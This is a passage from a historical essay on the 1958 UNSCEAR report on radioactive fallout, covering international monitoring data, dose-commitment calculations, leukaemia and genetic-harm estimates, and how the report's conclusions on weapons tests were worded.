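On 5 December 1958 the American delegate told the First Committee that, in support of UNSCEAR, the United States had helped to set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries, analysed some 25,000 samples and trained people from ten countries. He said that about 20 per cent of the reports and papers UNSCEAR had received came from the United States (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1011th Meeting*, 1958).

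The committee depended on American fallout data more than that last figure suggests. American laboratories analysed soil from countries that could not yet do it themselves, and Canada's first strontium paper summarised American results from gummed film. Besides the United States, only Britain had released many strontium analyses from pot-type collectors. For its 1958 report, UNSCEAR mapped strontium-90 worldwide using about 350 stations, most of which belonged to the existing American system, according to Herran's chapter in Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues. The Atomic Energy Commission also supplied the standard samples that other laboratories used to check their methods.

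The Soviet Union contributed 24 of the papers the Commission listed, including three draft chapters for the 1958 report. Its scientists reported on fission products in the air and on how crops and cows took them up. They found an average of 2.3 strontium units in the bones of children from the Moscow district in late 1957. Japan sent analyses of rain, soil, food and bone, and of the ash from the *Lucky Dragon*. Mexico reported fallout from 13 stations. India had pressed harder than most for an international study, but the list includes only three Indian papers, two of them about natural radiation from thorium-bearing sands on its south-west coast.

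### Conflicts and gaps

India's delegate, Arthur Lall, told the First Committee in December 1958 that a few countries had provided the main data. He called these data "grossly inadequate" for calculating world-wide averages. Strontium-90 fell mostly between 10 and 50 degrees north, where much of the world's population lives, and countries disagreed considerably about how much had fallen there.

The submissions support his point. Canada's measurements differed from the American film results by factors of two to five. A Soviet paper estimated that some Soviet towns had accumulated about 30 millicuries of strontium-90 per square kilometre in 1954 and 1955, nearly five times what the New York collectors caught over almost the same period. Part of the difference may have been real, since fallout is uneven and the Soviet Union was testing on its own territory. But the Soviet scientists had estimated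 strontium from total activity, so the committee could not tell how much of the difference came from the method.

Coverage was thinnest in Asia and the Southern Hemisphere. Korea sent background radiation readings, South Africa sent six months of fallout measurements from 1956, and Australia described a monitoring programme it had not yet organised. Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand also reported on fallout, and British and American overseas stations covered some of the remaining area.

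The committee had no data from mainland China, which held more than a fifth of the world's people, because the Assembly had barred submissions from the People's Republic. The paper from Taiwan briefly noted radium in some Chinese and other waters, and radioactive sailfish and dolphin in nearby seas in June 1954. To average fallout over the world's population, the United Nations' *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958) used a factor that varied with latitude. In effect, the committee had to assume that China received as much fallout as other places at the same latitude.

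Averages could also hide people who received much more than everyone else. The Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged that monitoring should look for small areas with unusually high levels, and that facilities for doing this extensively had not been available. Barely six months after the committee finished its report, the Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert told the First Committee that some fallout consisted of particles so radioactive that cells touching them would die within hours. A monthly pot sample or a national average would not have revealed such particles.

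### Did the testing states bias the findings?

The United States and Britain supplied most of the measurements, and both had an obvious interest in low figures. In the conference abstract *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, Herran (2013) argues that governments used diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques to control the committee's scientific debate and public image. He also says that contacts among its scientists created an international network with "pretensions of objectivity and political independence".

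Some of the apparent confirmation of the American figures was weak. The American delegate pointed out in December 1958 that the committee's dose estimates closely matched those of the US National Academy of Sciences in 1956. The fallout estimates were likely to match because both bodies relied heavily on American measurements. The Atomic Energy Commission reported that British results agreed in general with American and Canadian ones, but these countries were allies, and two of them ran a joint surveillance network.

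There is better evidence that the testing states did not falsify their data. On average, the American film method gave higher strontium figures than chemical analysis, whereas a government trying to make fallout look small would have wanted lower ones. The United States and Britain also submitted unwelcome results. An American paper reported that the offspring of male mice exposed to neutrons from a bomb died earlier than normal, and suggested that a similar effect in humans could be a serious hazard. A British study of patients treated with X-rays for a disease of the spine supported the assumption that leukaemia had no threshold dose.

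Fallout was also hard to hide, because any country with a collecting pot and a competent chemist could measure what landed on its own territory. The Soviet Union had its own measurements and a strong motive to expose any American figures that were too low. Yet when Valerian Zorin attacked American testing in the First Committee, he cited UNSCEAR's findings in support and did not accuse the Americans of falsifying data. India complained that there were too few measurements, not that they were dishonest.

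National leanings showed more clearly in how scientists interpreted the evidence. A Soviet paper put the doubling dose, the dose that would produce as many new mutations as arise spontaneously, at about 10 roentgens. This was at the bottom of the 10 to 100 rem range in the United Nations calculations. A lower doubling dose means more genetic harm from the same fallout.

The states that tested weapons had the most influence over where fallout was measured. The American programme concentrated on long-range fallout and left out the heavy contamination close to explosions, although the United States did send UNSCEAR a medical report on the Marshall Islanders. The location of stations followed military needs and alliances, and few of the places without stations had the means to take their own measurements. The committee's figures for strontium in North America and Britain were therefore probably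 sound within the limits of the methods. Its worldwide averages were much less certain, and more measurements from the same stations would not have solved this problem.

### Why there was no international monitoring service

An international monitoring service could have put stations where national networks had none. The idea made no progress in 1955, but it reappeared in August 1958 in the Secretary-General's report to the UN General Assembly on strengthening and widening scientific work on radiation. The report's suggestions included an international monitoring service or laboratory, and experts and equipment for countries that needed them.

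Zorin rejected these suggestions for the Soviet Union, saying they would divert UNSCEAR from its main tasks and duplicate other organisations' work. South Africa's delegate did not want the committee to become "an operating agency" and thought it should study peaceful sources of radiation through other bodies, above all the new International Atomic Energy Agency. France also opposed new activities and proposed keeping the committee's budget the same. According to the UN General Assembly record, Sweden asked for more research and closer co-ordination, but no delegate at that meeting pressed for a monitoring service. Even India, which had complained most about the data, co-sponsored a resolution that left the committee's mandate unchanged.

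The objection about duplication was reasonable for X-rays and reactors but much weaker for bomb tests. South Africa's own delegate said that fallout from military uses was clearly outside the atomic energy agency's sphere. No other international body was doing the work that critics said UNSCEAR would duplicate.

The objectors may also have had other reasons. An independent service would have needed access to Soviet territory, and its analyses could have revealed details of weapons. France was preparing its first test, in the Sahara, and that June an Egyptian scientist had warned UNSCEAR that sandstorms could spread the fallout across Africa. None of the delegates gave such reasons, so their influence can only be inferred. Each government kept control of its own stations, and the Assembly renewed the committee in December without a monitoring service.

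In 1958 the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Meteorological Organization set up a more limited international network to monitor rain for fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. From 1961 the network sent samples to a laboratory in Vienna, and by 1965 it had 221 stations. It measured tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and two stable isotopes, but not strontium-90. Scientists increasingly used the results to study the movement of water.

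## How did the committee turn measured fallout into numbers of people harmed?

The measurements sent to UNSCEAR showed roughly how much strontium-90 and caesium-137 had landed in different parts of the world. To estimate the harm, the committee's experts also had to work out how much more would fall, how much of it would reach people's bodies, and how many illnesses a given dose would cause. The United Nations working paper *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* goes through these steps in order and ends with total numbers of people harmed, which the 1958 report does not give.

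The committee released the working paper without accepting it. The UN secretariat and a group of the committee's experts finished it just before the session of 9 to 13 June 1958, at which the committee adopted its report. The members did not have time to study the paper properly, but thought other scientists would find it useful. According to a United Nations record, the Secretary-General sent it out with the 1958 report on 10 August. The committee never endorsed the paper's totals, but most of its constants came from the annexes to that report, so it is a good guide to how the committee's experts reasoned.

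The group described the totals as numbers that existing knowledge could not rule out, and said that they were not the expected result, "not even the likely one". For strontium alone it listed 16 steps in the calculation, many of which required an assumption that nobody could yet check.

### From the stratosphere to the ground

The group treated the stratosphere as a tank with a slow leak. Tests add radioactive material to it, and each year a fixed fraction of whatever is there falls to the ground. Three equations describe this:

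F = kQ

dQ/dt = n − λQ − F

dD/dt = F − λD

The first gives the rate of fallout. The second gives the yearly change in the stratospheric stock, which grows with new tests and shrinks through radioactive decay and fallout. The third gives the yearly change in the deposit on the ground, which grows with fallout and shrinks through decay. The symbols stand for the following:

- **Q** is the amount of strontium-90 in the stratosphere, in millicuries for each square kilometre of the earth's surface. The group used the same figures for caesium-137.
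- **F** is the amount that falls on each square kilometre in a year.
- **D** is the amount that has built up on each square kilometre of ground.
- **n** is the amount that new tests add to the stratosphere in a year.
- **k** is the fraction of the stratospheric stock that falls in a year. The group used 0.1, which means an average stay of ten years. Other scientists had suggested values from 0.07 to 0.2.
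- **λ** is the fraction that decays in a year, 0.025 for both substances.

The group estimated that at the end of 1958 the strontium fallout rate would be 1.5 millicuries per square kilometre a year, and the deposit on the ground 5 millicuries per square kilometre. It took the fallout rate (F) to be proportional to the stock in the stratosphere (Q), so that F = kQ. With k at 0.1 per year, a rate of 1.5 implies a stock of 15 millicuries per square kilometre. By this estimate, three-quarters of the surviving strontium from past tests was still in the stratosphere.

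Nobody could predict how many more tests there would be, so the group worked out two cases. In one, new tests add just enough material (1.875 millicuries per square kilometre a year) to hold fallout at its 1958 level. In the other, they add 4.25 a year, the average for 1954 to 1958. That average equals the sum of the 15 millicuries per square kilometre in the stratosphere, the 5 on the ground and about 1.25 already lost to decay, divided by five years.

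If tests continued at the 1954–58 rate, the stock in the stratosphere would grow until it lost as much each year as the tests added. The stock loses 12.5 per cent a year (10 per cent as fallout and 2.5 per cent through decay), so it would level off at 4.25 ÷ 0.125, or 34. Fallout would then be 3.4 a year, and the deposit would level off at 3.4 ÷ 0.025, or 136. After a century of testing, the deposit would have reached about nine-tenths of that level.

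These figures are averages over the earth's whole surface, including the oceans. The group doubled them to allow for the heavier fallout where most people live, giving a fallout rate of 6.8 and a deposit of 272. The group thought this factor of 2 might drop towards 1 once testing stopped, but could not predict the change and used 2 throughout.

### Dose commitment

People receive the dose from a bomb test over decades, rather than all at once as with a medical X-ray, as material comes down from the stratosphere, lies on the ground and passes into food. The group estimated that the stratospheric caesium from all tests up to the end of 1958 would eventually give the average person's reproductive organs 24 mrem, of which people had received only 3.2 mrem by then.

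The group therefore calculated a dose commitment, the total average dose that a given practice, such as one year of testing, will deliver over all future time. Comparing only the current annual dose with natural radiation would have been misleading. In 1958 the average person was receiving about 1 mrem a year from stratospheric caesium, or 1 per cent of the natural dose, which the group took to be about 100 mrem. But each year of testing at the 1954–58 rate committed people to about five times that caesium dose.

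The easiest way to find the commitment from one year of tests is to work out the yearly dose if the same tests were repeated every year, because that dose levels off at the same number. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one year's tests deliver 3 mrem in the first year, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and nothing afterwards, for a commitment of 6 mrem. If the tests are repeated every year, then from the third year on people receive 3 mrem a year from the current tests, 2 from the previous year's and 1 from those of the year before that, which also makes 6. This is why the levelled-off figures of 6.8 and 272 matter even for one year of testing.

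Under the linear no-threshold assumption, the number of people harmed depends only on the total dose, not its timing. Each further year of testing at a given rate therefore adds the same number of cases, whether or not testing stops afterwards.

### Genetic harm

For genetic harm, the relevant dose is the one to the reproductive organs. Most of it comes from caesium-137, including caesium on the ground. Without any protection, a deposit of 1 millicurie per square kilometre would give the reproductive organs about 0.1 mrem a year. Buildings and uneven ground block some of the radiation, and weather carries some of the caesium away. The group divided this dose by 10 to allow for these effects, which left 0.01 mrem. Multiplying that by the deposit of 272 gives 2.7 mrem.

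The dose from caesium in food depends more on the current fallout rate than on the amount already in the ground, because plants take up little caesium from soil and the body soon excretes it. Measurements of people in Britain and the United States in 1956 and 1957 showed a dose of about 1 mrem a year, when fallout there was about 3 millicuries per square kilometre a year. Each millicurie per square kilometre therefore gave roughly 0.3 mrem, so a fallout rate of 6.8 millicuries per square kilometre a year gives 2.0 mrem a year.

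Together, the two sources came to about 4.8 mrem. The group added 0.5 mrem for tropospheric fallout, an estimate it considered very uncertain because nobody knew well enough where this material had landed. The total was 5.3 mrem for each year of testing.

To convert this dose into cases, the group also estimated the share of births already affected by spontaneous mutations (1 to 4 per cent) and the doubling dose for mutations (10 to 100 rem).

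The group then imagined a population in which everyone has children at 30 and dies at 70. In a population of constant size, one person in 70 is born each year. If everyone received the doubling dose by the age of 30, generation after generation, the number of affected births would eventually double. The extra cases each year would be the affected share (f) of one-seventieth of the population, while the dose each person received in a year would be one-thirtieth of the doubling dose (d). Dividing the first by the second gives the number of cases per person for each rem:

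(30 ÷ 70) × (f ÷ d)

With an affected share of 1 per cent and a doubling dose of 100 rem, this comes to 43 cases per million people for each rem. With 4 per cent and 10 rem, it comes to about 1,710. The group assumed a future world population of 5 billion, so one year of testing at the 1954–58 rate gave:

- **low estimate:** 0.0053 rem × 5,000 million people × 43 per million = about 1,140 people;
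- **high estimate:** 0.0053 rem × 5,000 million people × 1,710 per million = about 45,300 people.

The working paper gives a high estimate of 45,600, which is exactly 40 times 1,140. The small difference comes from rounding. These people would be born over many generations, and far more people would have the same conditions from other causes.

By the same method, one year of natural radiation causes between 21,500 and 860,000 cases. Fallout causes about 5 per cent as many at both ends of the range, because the uncertain genetic constants affect both estimates equally. The percentage was therefore much more certain than either number of cases. As with the estimates of the Federation of American Scientists, it was also the more comforting way to present the result, since even the low estimate for fallout meant more than a thousand seriously affected people for each year of testing.

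### From soil to bone marrow

For leukaemia the relevant dose is the one to the bone marrow, and most of it comes from strontium-90. The group calculated the commitment for people who got all their calcium from milk as follows:

1. The deposit on the ground levels off at 272 millicuries per square kilometre.
2. Each millicurie adds 0.15 strontium units to newly formed bone, which makes about 41 units. This constant came from measurements of milk in Britain and at Perry, New York, with an allowance for the body's tendency to put calcium into bone more readily than strontium.
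3. Each unit in bone gives the marrow 0.6 mrem a year, which makes about 24 mrem a year.
4. People's bones contain less strontium than newly formed bone does, because much of the mineral is older. The group multiplied by 0.5 to allow for this and for children's smaller amount of marrow, which left about 12 mrem.

The marrow gets only 0.6 mrem a year because the hard bone around it absorbs most of the energy. The bone itself gets about 2.5 mrem.

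The factor of 0.5 came from a simple model of the skeleton. In this model, calcium increases steadily until the age of 20 and then stays constant, while the body replaces half of its old bone mineral in 50 years. Children build new bone quickly and have most of their lives ahead of them, so they account for much of the dose. By the group's formulas, strontium taken up before the age of 20 contributes about seven-tenths of the total marrow dose.

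Nobody knew how fast the body replaces bone mineral, but the uncertainty made little difference. If replacement were faster, children would lose their strontium sooner but adults would take up more. Over the likely range of replacement rates and lifespans, the factor varied only between 0.5 and 0.8.

Diet made a much larger difference. For people who got all their calcium from rice, the group used Japanese measurements and a constant of 0.9 instead of 0.15. The other steps stayed the same, so the marrow dose was six times as high, or 73 mrem. Much of the difference arises because cows pass a smaller share of the strontium in grass into their milk than of the calcium, and people who eat rice don't get this protection. In the First Committee that December, the Soviet delegate Valerian Zorin said that milk products had lost much of the strontium found in cereals (UN General Assembly).

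Other estimates of the difference were smaller. The Federation of American Scientists had put it at about a factor of two for people who got their calcium mainly from vegetables. A draft of the 1958 report put it at up to a factor of five for rice, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, sent by the American mission to the United Nations in May 1958. Few people get all their calcium from one food, so the milk and rice figures are best read as two ends of a range. By every estimate, people in much of Asia would receive more strontium than people in North America or Britain from the same amount of fallout.

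### Leukaemia

The group assumed that a dose of 1 rem to the marrow would cause 1.5 extra cases of leukaemia a year per million people for 15 years. That makes 22.5 cases, which it rounded to 23. With a world population of 3 billion and a milk diet, one year of testing at the 1954–58 rate gave:

0.012 rem × 3,000 million people × 23 per million = about 830 cases

The working paper has 820, again because of rounding. If everyone ate rice instead, the total would be 4,920.

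The following table gives the results for both rates of testing. Each number covers all future years.

| Cases caused | By one year of natural radiation | By one year of tests that hold fallout at the 1958 level | By one year of tests at the 1954–58 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, milk diet | 6,800 | 365 | 820 |
| Leukaemia, rice diet | 6,800 | 2,190 | 4,920 |
| Major genetic effects, low estimate | 21,500 | 560 | 1,140 |
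| Major genetic effects, high estimate | 860,000 | 22,400 | 45,600 |

A year of testing at the 1954–58 rate would cause 12 per cent as many leukaemias as a year of natural radiation if everyone drank milk, and 72 per cent as many if everyone ate rice. The usual reassurance that fallout was a small fraction of natural radiation was therefore much weaker for people who lived mainly on rice.

The leukaemia and genetic rows are not quite comparable, because the group assumed a population of 3 billion for leukaemia and 5 billion for genetic harm. It did not explain why, but genetic harm extends further into the future, when the population would probably be larger. With 3 billion people, the genetic estimates for the 1954–58 rate would be about 680 and 27,400.

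The table also leaves out bone tumours, even though strontium irradiates bone about four times as strongly as marrow. The draft of the 1958 report did include an estimate of 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours a year if tests continued.

### Edward Lewis and the case against a threshold

Two years earlier, few experts would have multiplied such small doses by a leukaemia risk. The American and British studies of June 1956 contained little about cancer from fallout. Edward Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), did the most to change this. *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*, a thesis by Caron (2003), covers his work.

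Lewis's work grew out of a memo that George Beadle, the head of Caltech's biology division, circulated in July 1955. The Atomic Energy Commission assumed that people living near its Nevada test site could safely receive 3.9 roentgens a year. Beadle doubted this, because a 1950 study had found that American radiologists died of leukaemia at ten times the rate of other doctors. He suggested studying radiologists further and comparing high-altitude cities, where cosmic rays are stronger, with lower ones. Four months later Lewis wrote his own memo on how to collect such evidence.

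In May 1957 Lewis published a paper in *Science* comparing four groups of people exposed to radiation. He found that leukaemia increased in proportion to the total dose. He argued that leukaemia began with a mutation in a single body cell. Geneticists had found no threshold for mutations at doses as low as 25 roentgens, so leukaemia was unlikely to have one either. Caron calls this the first serious challenge to the idea that radiation causes cancer only above some threshold. The chemist Linus Pauling and others used Lewis's risk estimate to calculate how many leukaemia deaths the tests would cause.

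The group's leukaemia calculation has the same form as Lewis's, with a fixed number of cases for each unit of dose, however small the dose. Lewis had made this kind of calculation scientifically respectable, but the group did not list him in its references, and there is no sign that it took its numbers from him. It cited newer work, including a 1958 article by the British researchers Court Brown and Doll and a study of leukaemia among survivors of the Hiroshima bomb.

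Lewis also had to extrapolate a long way to apply his argument to fallout. The 12 mrem from a year of tests is about 2,000 times smaller than 25 roentgens, and people receive it over decades. In December 1958 Rolf Sievert told the First Committee that new research cast doubt on whether mutations remained proportional to dose when people received very small amounts over long periods. If leukaemia also came from mutations, he said, the effect of small amounts of strontium and caesium might be negligible. Lewis had used the same link between leukaemia and mutation to argue against a threshold. They disagreed about how cells respond to very small doses, and nobody had human data on that.

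### What if there was a threshold?

The group also considered what would follow if leukaemia did have a threshold. It chose the two assumptions, a threshold and no threshold, because they gave extreme results, and did not claim that either was more likely than something in between. It could say from the available data only that a threshold might lie anywhere between 0 and 400 rem.

With a threshold, dose commitments are no longer useful. What matters is whether any person's total dose, from all sources together, passes the threshold during that person's life. The group therefore calculated the highest average dose that people's marrow would receive over 70 years:

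| If tests at the 1954–58 rate stopped at the end of | Milk diet (mrem) | Rice diet (mrem) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 83 | 500 |
| 1968 | 235 | 1,420 |
| 1988 | 495 | 3,000 |
| Never | 1,130 | 6,760 |

Natural radiation gives the bone marrow about 7,000 mrem over a lifetime, so if nuclear testing continued indefinitely, it would roughly double the lifetime marrow dose of someone who ate mainly rice.

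Some cells and some people could receive doses much higher than these averages. Strontium does not spread evenly through bone, and some marrow cells lie in narrow cavities surrounded by bone. The group estimated that the most exposed cells would receive about ten times the average, or nearly 70 rem for people on a rice-based diet if testing never stopped. People in places with heavy fallout would receive more. Babies whose bones began to form when fresh fallout was at its peak would also receive about 10 mrem in their first year from the short-lived strontium-89, compared with a population average of 0.1 mrem a year.

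Even with a threshold dose for leukaemia, fallout could still cause some cases. If the threshold were 400 rem, worldwide fallout would cause none, but some people might exceed a threshold of 10 rem, especially if testing continued for decades. The group gave no number of cases for the lower threshold, noting only that fewer people would fall ill than would exceed it.

### Carbon-14

Nuclear explosions also produce carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that living things take up along with ordinary carbon. It loses half its radioactivity in about 5,600 years, so it delivers its dose far more slowly than strontium or caesium. The group estimated that dose in a separate calculation:

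1. Measurements in New Zealand and in northern countries showed that tests had raised the carbon-14 in the lower atmosphere by 5 to 10 per cent since 1954.
2. Only about a quarter of the new carbon-14 had come down from the stratosphere, if it behaved like strontium. The full increase would therefore be 20 to 40 per cent.
3. The carbon-14 would mix with the carbon in living things and the oceans, about 60 times as much as there is in the air. This would dilute the increase to between a third and two-thirds of 1 per cent.
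4. Natural carbon-14 gives the reproductive organs about 1.5 mrem a year, so the increase would add only 0.005 to 0.01 mrem.
5. The effect of the slow decay is the same as if this extra dose continued at full strength for 8,000 years, which makes 40 to 80 mrem in all.

Tests up to the end of 1958 had committed people to only about 27 mrem from the sources other than carbon-14 in the genetic calculation. Counting carbon-14 on the same basis would have multiplied the genetic estimates for those tests by 2.5 to 4.

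The group left carbon-14 out of its totals because most of the dose would arrive so far in the future that it was hard to compare with a dose received within a lifetime. The concern was reasonable, because the calculation would have to assume that the population and its medicine stayed the same for thousands of years. But leaving carbon-14 out fit poorly with the group's own principle that the timing of a dose does not matter, and it was in effect a decision not to count harm to very distant generations in the main total.

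The group also mentioned that when a carbon-14 atom in a gene decays into nitrogen, the change might itself cause a mutation. Nobody had yet measured how often this happened.

### Total cases and yearly cases

Annex D of the 1958 report estimated how many cases would occur in a year among the most heavily exposed generation, whereas the working paper counted all the cases that one year of tests would ever cause.

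The draft figures circulated before the report came out. In May 1958 Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the United Nations, told Washington that the draft estimated 2,000 to 30,000 leukaemias and 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects a year if tests continued (U.S. State Department). On 1 July Fenner Brockway, a member of the British Parliament, quoted the two upper figures to the Prime Minister (Hansard, 1958).

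If tests continued until fallout levelled off, the two ways of counting should produce similar results, for the same reason that the yearly dose would then equal the dose commitment from one year of tests. The group considered the annex's results fairly close to its own, but the draft's leukaemia figures were about six times as high as the working paper's range of 365 to 4,920.

The difference probably comes from how long the risk was assumed to last. Without limits on testing, the working paper's 70-year marrow doses range from 500 to 6,760 mrem. Multiplying these doses by 3 billion people and by 1.5 cases per million for each rem gives 2,250 to 30,400 cases a year, almost exactly the draft's range. This method treats everyone, including children, as if they had already received a full lifetime's dose, and assumes the risk never fades. The working paper counted each dose when people received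 it and assumed the risk ended after 15 years.

Most of the difference between the estimates of 30,000 and 820 leukaemias came from choices about diet, how long the risk lasted and how to count cases. A reader who saw only the two figures could easily have thought that the experts disagreed about how dangerous fallout was.

### Which assumptions mattered most?

The next table shows how much the main assumptions affected the estimates.

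| Assumption | Values considered | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for leukaemia | None, or up to 400 rem | Leukaemias could fall from thousands to none |
| Doubling dose and share of births already affected | 10 to 100 rem; 1 to 4 per cent | Changes genetic cases 40-fold |
| Source of calcium | Milk or rice | Changes leukaemias sixfold |
| Carbon-14 | Left out or included | Raises genetic cases from past tests 2.5 to 4 times |
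| Protection from buildings, uneven ground and weathering | Division by 3 to 21 | Changes the genetic dose from 5.3 mrem to about 11 or 4 |
| Duration of leukaemia risk | 15 years or the rest of life | Raises leukaemias 2.3 times |
| Rate of future testing | Fallout held at the 1958 level, or the 1954–58 rate of testing | Roughly doubles all cases |
| Replacement of bone mineral | Slow or fast | Changes the marrow dose by up to 1.6 times |

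How long material stayed in the stratosphere, which meteorologists had argued about for years, had a smaller direct effect. With an average stay of ten years, 80 per cent of the strontium would fall before it decayed, and across the range of stays that scientists had suggested, this share varied only from 74 to 89 per cent. The average stay mattered more for estimating how much strontium was in the stratosphere, because the group calculated that amount from the fallout rate. An average stay of five years would have halved the estimate.

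The two largest uncertainties were biological, so more fallout measurements could not have reduced them. Better food data could have narrowed the range between the estimates for milk and rice, because the group had rice measurements from only one country. South Africa's delegate to the First Committee was particularly struck by the 1958 report's warning that any such evaluation could produce only tentative estimates with wide margins of uncertainty.

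The group assumed that strontium in soil would remain available to plants until it decayed, which probably made the leukaemia estimates too high. But it left out carbon-14 and bone tumours, which made the totals too low. The actual harm from testing could therefore have been higher than the high estimates or, if leukaemia has a threshold dose, lower than the low ones.

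## What did the 1958 report conclude, and how was its wording settled?

UNSCEAR's members adopted their report unanimously in June 1958, after voting down a Soviet proposal and an Indian one for what it should say about weapons tests. They recorded both votes in footnotes to the paragraph they finally agreed on. They had to work quickly because the General Assembly, after arguing the previous autumn over whether the committee was enough, had asked for its report as soon as possible.

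### The debate of November 1957

On 7 November 1957 Czechoslovakia asked the First Committee to call a large international conference on radiation and human health, to meet by the beginning of 1959. According to the United Nations' *First Committee 894th Meeting* (1957), its delegate argued that strontium from past tests would fall in growing amounts until about 1980 even if testing stopped at once. He quoted a Japanese scientist's warning that genetic damage would become visible only when it was too late to act, and called for an immediate end to tests.

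James Wadsworth, for the United States, answered that UNSCEAR was already collecting the findings of specialists from around the world. He thought it strange to judge its work inadequate before it had finished. He suspected that the Czechoslovak proposal might lead to a "propaganda conference" at which scientists gave opinions outside their own fields.

The Soviet delegate supported the conference. In the United Nations' *First Committee 895th Meeting* (1957), he complained that the Americans had compared fallout with the radiation from luminous watch dials and that Britain had called it negligible. Jules Moch, for France, thought a conference would be useful if governments were keeping their results secret, but said they were not. He thought the conference would only draw attention to existing disagreements, which reflected moral and political readings of the science.

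Moch was partly wrong about secrecy, because the testing states still withheld most of the figures on how much fission each explosion had produced. A conference might also have brought in scientists whom no government had chosen. But UNSCEAR's report was due by 1 July 1958, less than eight months away, so there was a good case for waiting for it.

The Assembly decided to wait for UNSCEAR's report. On 14 November it adopted resolution 1147 (XII), which asked the committee to complete the report "at the earliest possible date". The committee was to make it available to governments and to the second UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva in September 1958. The Assembly also put the report on its own agenda for that autumn, according to the United Nations record.

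The debate also made it harder for American officials to dismiss UNSCEAR's report as political if they disliked its conclusions. In arguing against the conference, Wadsworth had praised the committee as "a real mobilization of international scientific resources" and urged governments to respect its scientific integrity.

### What the report contained

The full committee met only for short sessions. So from mid-1956 a few scientists stayed at UN headquarters to prepare its work, according to an article from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Many of them belonged to national delegations and gave up a year of their own research to do it.

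The report runs to 228 pages, most of them technical annexes. The main chapters are short. UNSCEAR's *Somatic effects of radiation* (1958), on harm to exposed people, has eight pages, and UNSCEAR's *Genetic effects of radiation* (1958) has six. A list of the papers the committee had received takes up another 22.

Chapter VII, the final chapter, combined the measurements with the biology. India's delegate, Arthur Lall, told the First Committee in December 1958 that no previous international document had attempted to estimate the hazards from different sources of radiation (UN General Assembly). Delegates and journalists quoted this chapter more than any other, and UNSCEAR's members argued over it most.

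### Fallout compared with other sources

Chapter VII included a table of the doses people received from natural radiation, medicine, work and fallout. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, an intergovernmental body of lawyers, was studying whether nuclear tests were legal, and its *Report of the Sixth Session* (1964) reprints much of the chapter, including the fallout figures. Those figures cover stratospheric fallout from the weapons already exploded when the chapter was written.

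The next table compares those figures with natural radiation, using the 100 mrem a year that the committee's experts assumed in their working paper.

| | Reproductive organs, over 30 years | Bone marrow, over 70 years, milk diet | Bone marrow, over 70 years, rice diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout from past tests (mrem) | 10 | 160 | 960 |
| Natural radiation (mrem) | 3,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Fallout as a share of natural radiation | 0.3 per cent | 2 per cent | 14 per cent |

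The marrow doses are nearly twice those in the working paper, which gave 83 and 500 mrem for the same tests. The committee based its figures on the strontium expected in the bones of young children, where levels were highest. The working paper halved the dose to allow for the older bone in most people's skeletons, which probably explains the difference.

The National Academy of Sciences' 1956 estimate of Americans' dose from medical X-rays was about as large as the natural dose to the reproductive organs in the table. Occupational exposure could be high for individual workers, but medical and occupational exposure each reached only a fraction of the population, while natural radiation and fallout reached everyone.

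Comparisons like these suited the governments that were testing. In November 1957 Wadsworth used the Academy's estimates to argue that tests had raised the natural radiation level for Americans by less than an eighth, and probably by no more than a fortieth, while medical X-rays had raised it by about two-thirds. He added that wider use of X-rays could more than cancel the benefit of stopping tests. A year later the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that UNSCEAR had shown the dose from fallout to be "minute" compared with other causes, and mentioned luminous watches, television sets and the X-ray machines in shoe shops (Hansard (1958)). John Rankin, an opposition member, asked whether it was wise to add to these dangers by political decisions. Macmillan replied that it was right to look at the matter as a whole.

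Macmillan's description fits the dose to the reproductive organs, but not the dose to the bone marrow of people who lived mainly on rice. His comparison also did not answer Rankin's question, because a larger risk is no reason to accept a smaller one that does not benefit the person exposed.

The figures were also averages, and the committee acknowledged that they left out local exposures. It wrote that nobody could in general calculate the doses close to a test site, and mentioned the harm to the Marshall Islanders and the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*. In some areas farther away, fallout had roughly doubled the natural radiation rate for a few days after a test. The committee had too little information to judge how much such temporary increases mattered.

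### The general conclusions

The committee's first general conclusion was that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause harmful genetic effects, "and perhaps also somatic" ones. The word "perhaps" left open whether cancer had a threshold. The members knew that some immediate effects, such as reddening of the skin, occurred only above a certain dose, but they wrote that it was uncertain whether some of the most delayed effects had a threshold.

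The committee was more confident about mutations, but not equally in every chapter. In the chapter on genetics, it described as accepted the view that mutations increased in direct proportion to dose, even at very low levels. In chapter VII, it admitted that this view rested on theory and on limited experiments with fairly high doses, and asked for experiments at the lowest practicable doses. The conclusion about "the smallest amounts" was therefore as much a shared working assumption as a finding.

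The members also considered genetic harm that no doctor would notice in an individual. Besides causing hereditary disorders, mutations might slightly affect characteristics that everyone has, such as intelligence and length of life. They thought that such an effect on a whole population could be serious, and that nobody could yet estimate it.

The committee's second main conclusion was that even a slow rise in radiation might do appreciable damage to large populations before anyone could definitely identify the cause, because the harm appears late and looks like illness from other causes. The working paper estimated 820 leukaemias from a year of testing. Spread over many years and the whole world, these would have been impossible to pick out from other cases, so a government that waited for visible harm would have acted too late.

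The members then asked which exposures people could still change. Nobody could alter natural radiation or remove the strontium and caesium already in the stratosphere. Doctors, employers and governments could change medical exposure, occupational exposure and weapons testing.

They also warned that their estimates could be too low or too high. According to *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, an N.Z. Press Association newspaper report of 11 August 1958, they urged humanity to "proceed with great caution in view of a possible underestimation". They added that they could not rule out having exaggerated the hazards of long exposure to low levels of radiation, and that only further research could settle the question.

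The committee treated the two possible errors differently, drawing practical advice only from the first. This was reasonable because nobody could reverse the hazard once the material was in the stratosphere. But deciding how much caution is justified depends on values as well as evidence, so the committee came close to giving a kind of advice that its mandate did not mention.

### Paragraph 54

It came closest in paragraph 54 of chapter VII, which contains its conclusion about weapons tests. The argument has five steps:

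1. Contamination from nuclear explosions is "a growing increment to world-wide radiation levels".
2. This creates "new and largely unknown hazards to present and future populations", and the people exposed cannot control them.
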